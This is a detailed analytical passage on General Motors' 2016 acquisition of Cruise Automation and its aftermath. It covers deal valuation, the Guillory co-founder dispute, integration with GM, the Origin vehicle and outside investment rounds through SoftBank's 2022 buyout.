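Founders who sell to a large company often leave within a year or so, worn down by meetings and approvals. Others "vest in peace", as Griffith puts it, staying only until they have collected their shares. Vogt wanted to avoid both outcomes. During the negotiations he asked Emmett Shear, his co-founder at Justin.tv, how Twitch had arranged its sale to Amazon. Shear had made it clear to Amazon that Twitch needed independence to keep the people who had built it. After the sale he stayed on as chief executive, few of the other executives quit, and the number of users doubled.

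Vogt copied the structure. Cruise would run as an independent unit, and its leaders would receive a large part of the money only if they stayed and met milestones. According to Griffith, the retention payments mainly concerned Vogt and Daniel Kan. The milestone payments depended on progress in both the technology and its commercial use, but GM did not disclose the targets.

Retention pay reduces the risk that employees will leave, while milestone pay rewards them for finishing the work. Milestone pay also helps when buyer and seller disagree about what a company is worth. Nobody could value Cruise's software with any confidence in early 2016. If Vogt was sure that cars running it would soon carry passengers, he could accept a promise of more money when they did, and GM would owe that money only if he was right.

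GM hired specialists for this part of the contract. Its law firm, Fenwick, named 20 lawyers who worked on the purchase, five of whom specialised in executive pay and employee benefits, the same number as worked on intellectual property.

Twitch was an imperfect model for Cruise, however. It had 55 million users and had made a profit before Amazon bought it, so Amazon could largely leave it alone. Cruise had no customers, and its software had to work inside cars that GM designed and built. It couldn't be as independent of its owner as Twitch was, even if a contract gave it its own office and chief executive.

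### Price per employee and the investors' return

Press reports often measured the deal by Cruise's size or its last valuation. The results depend heavily on which price one uses.

| Measure | At $581 million | At $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Per employee, with 40 staff | $14.5 million | $25 million |
| Multiple of the $90 million valuation | 6.5 | 11 |
| Share of GM's 2016 research and development spending | 7% | 12% |

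The price per employee reflects how scarce self-driving engineers were, but it isn't what any of them received. Shareholders received the money at closing in proportion to their holdings, so a venture firm could collect more than most of the staff. GM was also paying for software and for time it might otherwise have lost in competing with Google.

Venture investors had set the $90 million valuation by buying a minority of the shares, whereas GM was buying control and would have sole use of the technology. GM could therefore have paid 6.5 times as much without Cruise's cars improving by the same factor, though they may have improved a great deal in the intervening months. The higher multiple is close to what Amazon paid for Twitch. Griffith reports that Amazon's $970 million, which also included incentives, was about ten times Twitch's last private valuation. Vogt was copying the terms of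 that sale, so he may well have had its price in mind too.

GM could easily afford either total. It spent $8.1 billion on research and development in 2016, and the payment at closing equaled less than four weeks of that spending. In the first half of the year it spent nearly $800 million in cash on Lyft and Cruise combined, and it still had $20.1 billion in its automotive business at the end of June. The price is therefore weak evidence of GM's confidence in robotaxis, because a company of that size could reasonably pay $581 million for a chance at a new business it thought would probably fail. The billions it later spent on Cruise are a much better measure of its commitment.

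The $581 million is a better basis for calculating early investors' returns than the headline figure, because retention pay goes to employees. Spark Capital and the other Series A investors held an estimated 14% of Cruise, worth about $81 million at closing, and would have made 6.5 times their money in well under a year. One of the two AngelList syndicates probably invested at about the same valuation, which would have turned its $100,000 into roughly $650,000 before fees.

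Y Combinator had paid about $17,000 for 7% of the company. The Series A would have reduced this to about 6%, worth $35 million at closing, or some 2,000 times the original payment. The true figure was probably different, because the seed investors' debt also turned into shares, which would have diluted Y Combinator further. But if Primack is right that the $581 million excluded unvested shares, everyone whose shares had vested received a larger portion of it. Either way, one return this large can pay for hundreds of startups that return nothing. Business Insider's *Car startup Cruise settles case after suing a cofounder* (2016) called the sale the largest in Y Combinator's history, which is true only if the price is counted as the full $1 billion, because Twitch had sold for $970 million.

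### Jeremy Guillory's claim to half the company

Five days after GM's announcement, Jeremy Guillory asked for a share of the proceeds. He was the mechanical engineer who had applied to Y Combinator with Vogt in October 2013, and he said he owned half of Cruise. Half of $581 million is about $290 million, although later funding rounds would have diluted any such stake.

Vogt denied that he owed Guillory anything but offered to settle with his own money. *Alleged Co-Founder Fires Back In Ownership Fight Over Self-Driving Car Startup* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reports that Vogt offered $1 million, then $1.5 million, and was willing to recognise Guillory as a co-founder if he gave up his ownership claim. Guillory let the 8 April deadline pass. He said it had left him too little time to find a lawyer, and that Cruise investors had threatened to ruin his reputation if he refused.

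Cruise and Vogt then sued, asking a San Francisco court to declare that Guillory owned no part of the company. According to Kokalitcheva (2016), in *GM's $1 Billion Acquisition Caught in Legal Battle*, they said that Vogt and Guillory had talked about working together for about a month before deciding that their personalities and visions didn't match. They said that Guillory had written no code and built no product, and that Vogt had gone to the Y Combinator interview alone. They also said that Cruise had never issued Guillory any stock options, according to AutoRacing1's *Legal Fight over GM's Acquisition of Cruise Automation*.

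Guillory countersued on 14 April. He held a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had been working on driverless cars long before he met Vogt. By his account, Cruise was an empty company with no product concept until he brought in his own approach, called Auto Cruise. The two had agreed in writing to split the company equally. Guillory would perfect the autopilot, while Vogt would provide the initial funding, organise the business and raise more money. Guillory said that Vogt later dismissed him without his agreement. His legal claims included promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a promise if someone has relied on it and been harmed as a result.

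Guillory's best evidence was the application to Y Combinator. Kokalitcheva obtained a copy, which described Cruise's ownership as a "50/50 split between Kyle and Jeremy", and the two men also appeared together in the application video. StrictlyVC and Business Insider's *The guy who says he cofounded the startup GM just bought* (2016) both presented these as his only evidence. The application makes it hard to accept that Guillory was only someone Vogt had consulted, but it doesn't settle whether a man who left after a month should keep half of a company that others spent more than two years building. Startups usually prevent such disputes by having founders earn their shares over several years, so a partner who leaves within weeks takes little or nothing.

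Sam Altman, then Y Combinator's president, made the dispute public on 13 April by posting Cruise's lawsuit online. He called Guillory's claim "completely baseless and opportunistic". Altman was not a neutral witness, because he had known Vogt for years and Y Combinator owned part of Cruise, but he also ran the programme that had received the application.

The claim was awkward for GM because it was buying all of Cruise's stock and could not be certain who owned it. In its lawsuit, Cruise complained of an "unnecessary and damaging delay" to the sale. GM publicly supported Cruise and said it still expected to close in the second quarter, as it had planned in March. The sale closed on 12 May with both lawsuits pending, which suggests that GM thought the dispute would affect who got the money but did not threaten its ownership.

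Cruise and Guillory settled the week after GM's purchase closed. *Jeremy Guillory and Cruise Automation Resolve Dispute* (Guillory, 2016) announced the agreement on 19 May, and *GM's Self-Driving Car Startup Settles Co-Founder Dispute* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported the same day that the purchase had closed the week before. Griffith gives the opposite order, which these dated documents contradict. Both sides dropped their lawsuits, and Cruise and Vogt acknowledged Guillory as an initial co-founder. The parties did not disclose how much he received, and no court ruled on whether the line in the application had made him an owner.

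## How Cruise was run inside General Motors

When the sale closed in May 2016, Kyle Vogt and Daniel Kan became the youngest senior directors at GM, a company with 216,000 employees. They reported to Doug Parks, who ran GM's work on autonomous vehicles. Cruise kept its office in San Francisco, did its own hiring and wrote the driving software. GM provided money, cars and people who knew how to build them.

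When a part broke on one of the company's Chevrolet Bolts, Cruise's staff could phone the GM team that had designed it, Griffith reported. They could also use GM's testing centre in Warren, Michigan. Suppliers paid attention to Kan because he wrote from a GM email address, which he said "opens all the doors".

GM planned to spend $600 million on self-driving vehicles in 2017, according to The Detroit Bureau. That was more than 30 times what Cruise had raised from investors before the sale. Cruise had joined GM as one unit within Parks's team, but within 18 months, by October 2017, GM had more or less handed it the carmaker's automated vehicle development, the same outlet wrote.

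### From hand-fitted Bolts to the Orion factory

Cruise began working with the Bolt before customers could buy one. On 18 May 2016, six days after the sale closed, a firm that photographs prototypes spotted several Bolts in San Francisco with cameras and sensors on their roofs. Vogt appeared in one of the pictures. Fortune (2016) noted that GM wasn't due to start regular production until October, and that it was unclear whether the cars were driving themselves. Six days is very little time to equip a car, so the two companies had probably started the work before the deal was final.

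Cruise's staff fitted out these first Bolts themselves. The basement of the San Francisco office, which had a single ramp to the street, was full of cars with names such as Platypus and Narwhal on their hoods. The workshop could turn out a few dozen test cars, but a taxi service would need thousands.

In December 2016 Mary Barra announced that GM would build its next generation of self-driving cars at its plant in Orion Township, Michigan, which also made the ordinary Bolt. According to Michigan Public (2016), she also chose the Detroit area as GM's main location for testing in winter conditions, which San Francisco could not offer.

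Production began in January 2017. Carrier Management (2017) reports that the cars first went down the same assembly line as the Bolts GM sold to customers, then moved to another area of the plant, where workers installed the computers, sensors and other hardware. Cruise had developed the self-driving equipment in San Francisco. According to AutoTrader.ca (2017), sharing the regular line let GM check whether its methods for building autonomous cars would work at higher volumes.

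By 13 June GM had finished 130 cars, which joined more than 50 earlier ones in San Francisco, Scottsdale and the Detroit area, according to General Motors' *GM Produces First Round of Self-Driving Chevrolet Bolt EV Test Vehicles* (2017). Carrier Management counted GM among the first carmakers to mass-produce self-driving vehicles. That description was generous, since GM had built little more than one car per working day over five and a half months, and Barra wouldn't say whether it planned to make more.

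Cruise could have got a fleet of that size without belonging to a carmaker, as Google had by ordering its 100 minivans from Chrysler. Ownership probably helped Cruise more with revisions, because its engineers could change the equipment and have the same plant build the new version. A third generation of the car followed in September 2017, three months after GM announced the 130. By Cruise's count, about 40% of the hardware in its Bolts was unique to self-driving. InsideHook's *GM Just Won the Race to Bring the First Self-Driving Car* (2017) quotes a September post in which Vogt wrote that the plant covered the area of 75 football fields and needed the cooperation of more than 1,000 people.

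### Speed against durability

Parks told Griffith that Cruise's people were "focused on getting two to three cars to work", while GM's had to get 20,000 to 30,000 cars to work. He added that Cruise lacked the expertise "to make a vehicle durable over many miles". Cruise had spent two years preparing for demonstrations, where its engineers could fix whatever broke, whereas a GM car has to run for years with no engineer nearby.

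More than three years after the sale, Vogt said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the conflict came from what each company rewarded. Carmakers promote people who follow the process and deliver on time and on budget, because a plant that stops for a day loses millions of dollars. Cruise rewarded people for solving hard problems in any way they could, including with crazy ideas that would fail nine times out of ten.

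The early months were uncomfortable for Cruise's founders. They were used to approving their own budgets, and now they sat in meetings where committees of executives had to sign off. By September 2016, nobody from Cruise had visited GM's office in Palo Alto, less than an hour away.

Cruise also influenced GM. Parks's team replaced its daily staff meeting, where everyone reviewed projects, with a 15-minute daily call like Cruise's about the problem holding the team back most. Nobody could go away for a week to write a proposal any more. Parks said the new instruction was "Take the next 23 hours and answer the question."

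In July 2017 Vogt told a conference audience that working inside a large company "has not been smooth sailing". He said the two companies had taken six months to a year to learn to work well together, according to Fortune's *Cruise CEO*. Some people at GM had probably seen Cruise's staff as arrogant youngsters telling them how to do their jobs, and Vogt conceded that his side had gone "way too far in that direction" at first. The companies eventually divided authority by experience, with GM's veterans to lead on assembly plants and how a car fits together, and Cruise on complex software that needs many rounds of revision.

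Vogt was still working for GM when he told this story, so he had reason to make it end well. But he did move towards Parks's view of the problem. Vogt wrote in *Why Our People Matter Most* (April 2018) that self-driving cars look "seductively easy to build" even to brilliant engineers. His own company had a car steering itself down Highway 101 within three months.

### A research arm or a business

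Vogt and GM also had to settle Cruise's role within the company. Vogt told Spark Capital that he hadn't thought enough before the sale about what being part of GM would be like, and that GM was inclined to treat Cruise as a research and development arm. Cruise would have written the software and passed it to other parts of GM, which would have decided where to offer rides, what to charge and how to look after the cars.

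"I wanted to build the whole business," Vogt said. He argued that nobody yet knew the best way to run a ride service, so one group should be able to try things quickly and fail without asking permission. A fault that passengers notice may lie in the software, the pick-up point, the cleaning or the app, and a team that controls all of them can fix it sooner. Vogt asked GM to treat Cruise as it would a new product, and GM agreed. Barra has said that GM let Cruise keep responsibility for both the technology and its commercial use. In July 2017 Cruise announced Cruise Anywhere, a programme that let its San Francisco employees use the cars as a ride service.

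The argument is good for a small experiment but gets weaker as the service grows, because a mistake by a taxi company with hundreds of cars on public streets does far more harm than a failed test. GM had given Cruise's managers wide freedom in running the service, but it still bore much of the financial risk and could also suffer if the public lost trust. It took over daily management only after the October 2023 crash.

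### Growth, Strobe and Voyage

Cruise had about 40 employees at the time of the sale, more than 100 by September 2016 and close to 200 by June 2017. In April 2017 GM announced a $14 million expansion in California that would add an estimated 1,163 full-time jobs by 2021. By 2023 Cruise had about 3,800 employees, so the original 40 would have made up about 1% of the staff even if all of them had stayed.

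Most of this growth came through ordinary hiring, but two small purchases brought in whole teams. On 9 October 2017, GM announced it was buying Strobe, a lidar developer in Pasadena, California. Strobe's 11 employees went to work with Cruise, according to Transport Topics' *GM Buys Lidar Startup Strobe to Accelerate Self-Driving Cars*, and Vogt didn't disclose the terms.

Vogt considered lidar the main obstacle to putting self-driving cars on the road in large numbers. The units on sale cost tens of thousands of dollars, had complicated moving parts and performed too poorly for high speeds and bad weather. Strobe was putting the whole sensor on a single chip, which Cruise expected to cut the cost by 99%. Strobe's sensor also measured an object's speed as well as its distance, so the software didn't have to calculate speed from successive readings. Even if the chip worked in a laboratory,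 it would still have to survive years of heat and vibration on a car.

In March 2021 Cruise bought Voyage, a self-driving startup spun off from the online education company Udacity. Voyage had chosen retirement communities, where traffic moves slowly, as its first market, while Cruise had chosen the streets of San Francisco for its taxis. The purchase brought Cruise people who had worked on an easier version of the same problem.

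### What research on acquired startups predicts

GM's difficulty with Cruise is a common one, which business researchers call the coordination-autonomy dilemma. A large company has to connect an acquired startup to its own operations to use the technology, but doing so can disrupt the work that made the startup worth buying. *Organizing for Innovation* (2006), by Puranam, Singh and Zollo, examined how acquired technology firms launched new products. Firms that the buyer absorbed into its own structure launched them at a lower rate if they had never launched a product before the sale. Just after a purchase, this was true of all absorbed firms, including those with earlier launches. The effect disappeared among firms whose work had moved past these early stages.

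Cruise had never launched a product, so these results support GM's decision to leave it separate in 2016. Even so, Cruise did not receive permission to charge for driverless rides until June 2022, six years after the sale. One company's history can't show whether a merged Cruise would have taken longer or found the durability problems sooner.

Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri found in *Integrating Acquired Capabilities* (2009) that buyers have a reason to merge a startup into their own organisation, rather than keep it separate, when the two sides' work is highly interdependent. A merger is less necessary when they already share enough knowledge to coordinate without one. Cruise and GM were highly interdependent, because the software had to control GM's brakes and steering, but they shared little knowledge at first. Much of the first six to twelve months that Vogt described went into building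 that shared knowledge. Strobe's engineers, by contrast, went straight into Cruise's team. This also fits the theory, because a lidar chip is useless to Cruise unless it works with the rest of the car.

The other danger is that the acquired employees leave. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, measured this with American census records that link workers to their employers. He followed 230,000 employees of 3,700 high-tech startups that were less than ten years old when larger firms bought them between 1990 and 2011. He compared them with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers had hired normally in the same year, matching them by pay, age and sex. In the first year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of similar regular hires. The gap narrowed over the next two years.

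Kim's explanation is that regular hires chose their employer, while most acquired workers had no say. To test this, he measured how much a company resembled a startup by the share of its former employees who had moved to young firms. He counted an acquired worker as mismatched if the startup scored higher than the buyer. In the first year, mismatched workers were roughly 50% more likely to leave than other acquired workers. For regular hires, a mismatch made no significant difference. High earners were especially likely to leave. The records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, although Kim excluded anyone who had spent less than two quarters with the buyer.

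At these rates, GM would have lost about 14 of Cruise's 40 people in the first year, compared with 5 of 40 regular hires. The risk was probably higher for Cruise, whose engineers were well paid, in great demand and now working for a 108-year-old carmaker. The growth in headcount doesn't show whether GM avoided these losses, because a company can double its staff while losing a third of its original employees. But the growth made such losses matter less over time. By June 2017, about four in five of Cruise's employees had joined after the sale, knowing that GM owned the company, so Kim would have counted them as regular hires.

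*Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim 2024), the later version of the study, finds that the gap in departures is smaller when the workers had been at the startup longer, the founders stayed, or the buyer kept the startup separate. Cruise's founders stayed and General Motors kept the company separate, but nobody had worked there for even three years.

However, buyers choose which startups to keep separate, so those startups may have differed from the others from the start. *Target Startup's Organizational Structure and Acquirer's Integration-Separation Decision* found that buyers more often separate startups with a complex internal structure. With 40 people, Cruise was unlikely to be complex, so its independence probably owed more to the terms Vogt had negotiated than to the usual reasons for keeping a startup separate.

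GM had tied much of the retention money to Vogt and Kan, and newer research supports that choice. Seitz and Lehmann, in *Does acqui-hiring pay off?* (2026), studied 454 founders who joined Google or Meta through 241 purchases. Single founders were harder to keep than whole founding teams, and preserving the ranking among co-founders helped retention. At Cruise both men stayed after the sale, with Vogt still above Kan. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) examines what happens when a startup loses a founder. It concentrates on early deaths because a death is less likely than a resignation to result from trouble at the company. After a founder died, more employees left, especially at older and larger startups. If this holds for resignations too, GM became more dependent on Vogt as Cruise grew.

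Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study in which 63% of acquired chief executives stayed up to the second year. Vogt stayed at GM for seven and a half years, through Dan Ammann's time as chief executive of Cruise, and resigned in November 2023. Kim puts the usual vesting period for retention awards at three to four years, so money from the original sale can't be the whole explanation for how long Vogt stayed.

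The purchase also affected GM's own engineers, who get little attention in accounts of Cruise. GM already had a self-driving team when it bought Cruise, and it then gave the lead to the newcomers. *Acquiring Firm Inventors' Performance*, a study of 334 pharmaceutical deals between 1990 and 2007, found that the buyer's existing inventors became less productive on average after a purchase, though drug patents are a rough guide to car software.

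### The Origin

The Origin was the vehicle that depended most on both companies. Cruise unveiled it in January 2020 as an electric vehicle for shared rides, with no steering wheel or pedals. GM planned to build it at its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, using its own electric platform and batteries. The idea came partly from GM, whose designers already had drawings of a similar vehicle when Cruise's people first visited their studio after the sale.

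Vogt thought ordinary cars made poor taxis because they waste a seat on the driver and leave the passengers behind with their knees against the seat in front. The Origin would be "a living room on wheels". But he didn't think comfort justified spending a billion dollars. Cruise decided to go ahead after its financial models showed that success would depend on the cost per mile.

A fleet operator's cost per mile depends heavily on the price of the vehicle and how far it travels before it wears out. Vogt has compared the business to an airline, which needs to keep its planes in the air for as many hours a day as possible. Cruise expected an Origin to cost about $50,000 to make in large numbers, and designed it to last a million miles. The table shows why that lifespan mattered. It assumes that each vehicle costs $50,000 and drives 250 miles a day.

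| Miles before the vehicle wears out | Vehicle cost per mile | Time to reach that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 cents | 1.1 years |
| 300,000 | 17 cents | 3.3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5 cents | 11 years |

These figures leave out charging, cleaning, repairs and remote assistance. Vogt's target covered the whole cost of a ride, which he wanted to cut to a third or a quarter of the cost of any other form of transport. As the last column shows, an Origin would have had to stay in daily use for about 11 years to achieve its full cost advantage, but Cruise had been through three generations of the Bolt in less than two years. If new sensors or computers had made the Origin obsolete after four years, it would have cost nearly 14 cents a mile unless Cruise could replace those parts cheaply.

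American safety standards are written for cars with controls for a human driver. The Origin had no steering wheel, so GM needed an exemption from the safety regulator NHTSA before it could put the car on public roads. The modified Bolts still had a steering wheel and pedals and could keep operating without an exemption.

Cruise said in May 2021 that it expected mass production to start in 2023, and the next month it announced that assembly of 100 pre-production vehicles had begun. GM and Cruise did not petition NHTSA for an exemption until February 2022. The factory was ready to start production a year later, but NHTSA still had not granted the exemption by September 2023. The low price depended on making the vehicle in large numbers, which GM could not sensibly do without permission to use it.

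GM could therefore supply the factory, the platform and the batteries on schedule and still have no vehicle it could put into service. It paused production in November 2023, after California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. When GM gave up robotaxis a year later, it had no use for a vehicle without controls for a human driver.

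## Outside investors, valuation and control, 2018 to 2022

GM owned all of Cruise for two years before it let other investors in. Between June 2018 and the end of 2021, outsiders paid about $3.8 billion for shares in Cruise, and GM bought $2.8 billion of shares in the same rounds. In March 2022 GM bought out the first of those investors, the Japanese technology group SoftBank, and Cruise gave up the idea of a stock market listing.

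### Why a carmaker sold part of its robotaxi business

The simplest reason for GM to seek outside money was cost. GM put $592 million into Cruise in 2017 alone (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*), slightly more than it had paid at closing to buy the company, and Cruise still had no service to sell. Outside investors could cover part of the spending and would share the loss if Cruise failed.

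Selling shares would also put a price on Cruise. A division has no share price of its own, so GM's shareholders could only guess what Cruise was worth. In May 2019, investors valued it at $19 billion, more than a third of the $54.7 billion that GM's publicly held shares were worth at the end of June. Cruise had no commercial service that year, while GM sold 7.7 million vehicles.

GM also needed to pay engineers in a way that would keep them at Cruise. The GM stock that Cruise's staff received in 2016 generally vested over three years, so much of it would no longer give them a reason to stay after 2019. More GM stock would have been a weak incentive. For example, a $10 billion rise in Cruise's value in mid-2019 would have raised the value of Cruise's own shares by about 50%, but GM's by 18% at most. In August 2018 Cruise's board approved a plan to pay staff in Cruise shares instead.

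Investors can't buy shares in a division, so GM set up a separate company, GM Cruise Holdings, on 23 May 2018 and moved the business into it. The shareholders' agreement, which GM attached to its annual report for 2019, sets out who could vote, who got paid first and who could block decisions.

### SoftBank's two payments

SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise through its Vision Fund, a very large technology fund. It paid $900 million when the deal closed on 28 June 2018. The other $1.35 billion would follow when Cruise was ready to deploy driverless cars commercially. GM invested $1.1 billion just before SoftBank's first payment.

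SoftBank received 900,000 preferred shares at $1,000 each. GM received 1.1 million preferred shares and 5.5 million common shares in return for its cash and the existing Cruise business. At SoftBank's price, GM's common shares would have been worth $5.5 billion, more than nine times the $581 million it had paid two years earlier, but this overstates its gain because GM had since spent heavily on Cruise and common shares are worth less than preferred ones. Valuing all 7.5 million shares at $1,000 each puts Cruise's worth at about $7.5 billion, excluding staff shares and SoftBank's second payment.

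SoftBank's preferred shares earned a dividend of 7% a year, which Cruise could pay in cash or add to what it owed SoftBank. If Cruise was sold or closed, SoftBank could either get its money back before the common shareholders were paid or share the proceeds with them, whichever was worth more. It could also convert the shares into common shares at any time.

Splitting the investment limited what SoftBank could lose before the cars worked. Cruise would receive the larger payment only after most of the difficult development was done. SoftBank also had to satisfy the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. If it hadn't by the time Cruise deployed its cars, SoftBank's dividend would have fallen to 3.5% and its preferred shares would have converted into 37.5% fewer common shares.

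### Honda's investment

In October 2018 Honda paid $750 million for 495,000 common shares, or about $1,515 each. That was roughly 50% more per share than SoftBank had paid four months earlier, even though Honda's shares lacked SoftBank's protections. According to the filing, Honda's stake was 5.7% on a fully diluted basis, which counts all the shares that options and conversions could create. Honda's price therefore valued Cruise at about $13.2 billion.

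Honda also agreed to contribute about $2 billion over 12 years. Most of this was an annual fee to use Cruise's trade names and for the exclusive right to develop a foreign market with Cruise. The rest was Honda's share of the cost of developing a vehicle, later named the Origin, with GM and Cruise. Cruise issued no shares for this money, so it didn't dilute existing shareholders.

In 2016 Vogt had turned down a minority investment from GM, partly because he expected it to scare off other carmakers. Even full ownership by GM didn't scare off Honda. But Honda was buying a commercial partnership as well as shares, and it may have accepted a high share price to get the partnership.

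### The rounds of 2019 and 2021

In May 2019 Cruise raised $1.15 billion. The new investors were mutual funds and pension plans, most of them connected with the fund manager T. Rowe Price. SoftBank and Honda also bought shares, but GM bought the most, investing $687 million, or 60% of the round. In 2021 Cruise raised $2.7 billion, with $1 billion coming from GM and the rest from Microsoft, Walmart, Honda and others.

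| Date | Main outside investors | Outside money | GM's money | Value of Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | SoftBank | $900 million | $1.1 billion | about $7.5 billion, before staff shares |
| October 2018 | Honda | $750 million | – | about $13.2 billion |
| May 2019 | T. Rowe Price funds and others | $463 million | $687 million | $19 billion |
| 2021 | Microsoft, Walmart and others | $1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | $30 billion |
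| **Total** | | **$3.8 billion** | **$2.8 billion** | |

The table leaves out Honda's annual fee and whatever else GM spent on Cruise in these years.

The $19 billion valuation is higher than GM's filing implies. According to the filing, the new shares made up 6.6% of Cruise. At $1.15 billion for 6.6%, the whole company was worth about $17.4 billion. The difference is close to the $1.35 billion that SoftBank had promised but not yet paid, so the $19 billion probably includes that money.

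The 2019 price is nevertheless the best evidence of what Cruise was worth to an investor who only wanted a return, because the mutual funds had no other business with it. Microsoft and Walmart had commercial reasons to invest, as Honda had in 2018. Microsoft's investment came with an agreement that made it Cruise's preferred cloud provider, and Walmart was working with Cruise on deliveries in Phoenix.

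A high valuation is also a poor guide to what investors would receive if the company did badly. If someone had bought Cruise for $2.05 billion at the end of 2019, then, leaving aside unpaid dividends, SoftBank would have taken back its $900 million and the investors in the 2019 round their $1.15 billion, leaving nothing for holders of other shares. GM owned most of the company but would have received only $687 million, a third of the price, for its part in the 2019 round.

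Investors who bought Cruise shares in 2019 and 2021 had no right to demand their money back. The shares would turn into tradable stock only if Cruise listed. Without a listing, investors could hope for a sale of the whole company or find a private buyer once the transfer restrictions ended, which for the 2019 shares was in May 2023.

### How GM kept control

GM's shares and SoftBank's preferred shares carried ten votes each, but SoftBank's would have dropped to one vote each if converted into common shares. Honda, the 2019 investors and the staff had one vote per share. Based on the shares issued in 2018, GM had about 87% of the combined votes of GM, SoftBank and Honda.

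At the end of 2019 Cruise's board had nine directors. SoftBank could name one of them after it received government clearance. Another was a security director, who had to put American national security ahead of Cruise's interests and needed the approval of both GM and SoftBank. GM could in effect name the other seven and give two of them a second vote. Honda could send an observer, who had no vote and had to leave when the board discussed matters too sensitive for a competitor to hear.

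GM's control could also lower its tax bill. American law lets a parent company include a subsidiary in its tax return if it holds at least 80% of the votes and value, and the agreement was written to keep GM above that threshold. GM could deduct Cruise's losses from its profits on trucks and cars. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a $1 billion loss at Cruise could save GM up to $210 million in tax.

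SoftBank was the only outside investor with much power to block Cruise's decisions. Cruise needed SoftBank's approval to change the agreement to SoftBank's disadvantage, to issue shares that ranked ahead of SoftBank's, or to make any deal with GM on worse terms than an unrelated company would have offered. The last requirement had a large exception, because it did not apply to the commercial agreements GM and Cruise already had.

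Cruise could not go public or sell itself without GM's written consent, which GM could refuse for any reason. If Cruise listed, the outside investors and staff would receive a class of shares with fewer votes than GM's, so GM could sell Cruise stock to the public and still choose most of the board.

### The dispute over a public listing

In 2019 Dan Ammann replaced Vogt as chief executive of Cruise, and Vogt stayed on as president and chief technology officer. Ammann had been GM's president when it bought Cruise and had once competed with Mary Barra for the top job at GM.

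Ammann and Barra disagreed over when Cruise should go public, as Bloomberg first reported and Mathews confirmed. *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO* (Hetzner, 2022) describes a broader conflict, in which Ammann was believed to be concentrating on a listing while Barra wanted Cruise to help GM with driver assistance. GM was developing Ultra Cruise, a successor to Super Cruise meant to handle 95% of driving situations with the driver's hands off the wheel. Ammann did not respond to Mathews's request for comment, so these accounts lack his side.

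Cruise had good reasons to list its shares. A listing would have let it raise money without waiting for GM or a few large investors, and use its stock to buy other companies. Its staff also needed a listing or something like it, because the stock units they had been earning since 2018 vested only once there was a way to turn them into cash.

GM also had good reasons to delay listing Cruise. A large sale of new shares could have pushed its stake below 80% and ended the tax deduction. Public shareholders would have expected Cruise to charge GM full price for any help with Ultra Cruise, and they could have sued if it didn't. Even with voting control, GM would have had to treat them fairly. A listing would therefore have left GM less free to use Cruise's engineers for its own cars, as Barra wanted to do by Hetzner's account.

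GM removed Ammann in December 2021, and Vogt became chief executive again. Hetzner reported that GM executives then told CNBC the two companies "totally align" on strategy. In March 2022 Cruise confirmed that it no longer planned to go public. Vogt said the company had plenty of cash and called a listing an unnecessary "distraction".

That same month, to give its engineers stock they could sell, Cruise dropped the condition that had kept their stock units from vesting, and 31 million units vested at once. GM would offer to buy staff shares every quarter at an estimated fair value. Vogt presented this as a way to compete with listed companies for engineers.

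The scheme was expensive because GM was now paying for shares that the public would have bought after a listing. According to GM's annual report for 2022, the change produced a one-time charge of nearly $1.1 billion. GM also spent about $600 million in cash on staff shares that year, and it bought most of the $500 million in new shares that Cruise issued to cover taxes on its employees' awards.

### What SoftBank earned

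Cruise met the condition for SoftBank's second payment in February 2022, when it began running fully driverless cars, according to Hetzner. SoftBank then owed Cruise $1.35 billion, but in March GM bought all of SoftBank's shares in Cruise for $2.1 billion and made the payment in SoftBank's place.

If SoftBank's only cost was the $900 million it paid in 2018, the $2.1 billion it got back about 3.7 years later was 2.3 times its investment. That is a yearly return of (2.1 ÷ 0.9)^(1 ÷ 3.7) − 1, or about 26%.

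That is probably too high, because SoftBank also sold GM the shares it had bought in the later rounds. GM's accounts help to set a lower limit. GM recorded $909 million of the price as a "deemed dividend", the amount by which the price exceeded the shares' value on its books, so that value was about $1.2 billion. If SoftBank had paid that much for the shares, it got back about 1.8 times its money, a return of between 17% and 20% a year depending on when it bought the later shares. Part of the $1.2 billion may be unpaid dividends rather than money SoftBank put in, in which case the annual return was closer to 26%.

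SoftBank did well, but it sold its shares for less than Cruise's own valuation implied they were worth. Cruise had split each share into 100 in 2019, so SoftBank's 900,000 shares had become 90 million. GM paid $2.1 billion, which comes to about $23 a share, or less if the payment also covered anything else. Cruise valued the stock units it granted to staff in 2022 at an average of $28.

SoftBank had reasons to accept a lower price. It couldn't freely sell its preferred shares to anyone else until June 2025, GM no longer wanted to list Cruise, and staying in would have cost SoftBank another $1.35 billion. The staff price was also an estimate, while a buyer had agreed to pay SoftBank's price.

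### What the buyout did to GM's exposure

GM spent $3.45 billion on the two transactions, nearly as much as all outside investors had paid for Cruise shares since 2018. Of that, $1.35 billion went to Cruise, while the other $2.1 billion went to SoftBank and did not fund Cruise's operations. If GM had left the agreement in place, SoftBank would have owed the $1.35 billion and GM would not have needed to spend anything at that point.

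The purchase raised GM's stake to about 80%, so GM would lose about $800 million for every $1 billion fall in Cruise's value. GM was likely to pay an even larger share of Cruise's future costs, because the remaining investors had no obligation to put in more and GM had just ruled out raising money for Cruise on the stock market.

GM expected Cruise to bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. If it did, $2.1 billion was a low price for a large block of its shares. The purchase also removed the one investor that could block deals between GM and Cruise. GM could now use Cruise's technology in its own cars without negotiating with a fund that wanted a profitable exit. GM's partners Honda, Microsoft and Walmart remained shareholders.

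In March 2022 GM gave up a promised $1.35 billion in outside funding. The timing was poor for a company that wanted to share its risks, because Cruise was about to expand its service and its adjusted operating loss rose from $1.2 billion in 2021 to $1.9 billion in 2022. GM also lost a useful check on its own judgement. In each earlier round, people outside GM had to decide whether to pay more for Cruise than the last investors had. After March 2022 that decision lay mostly with GM, whose executives had backed Cruise for six years.

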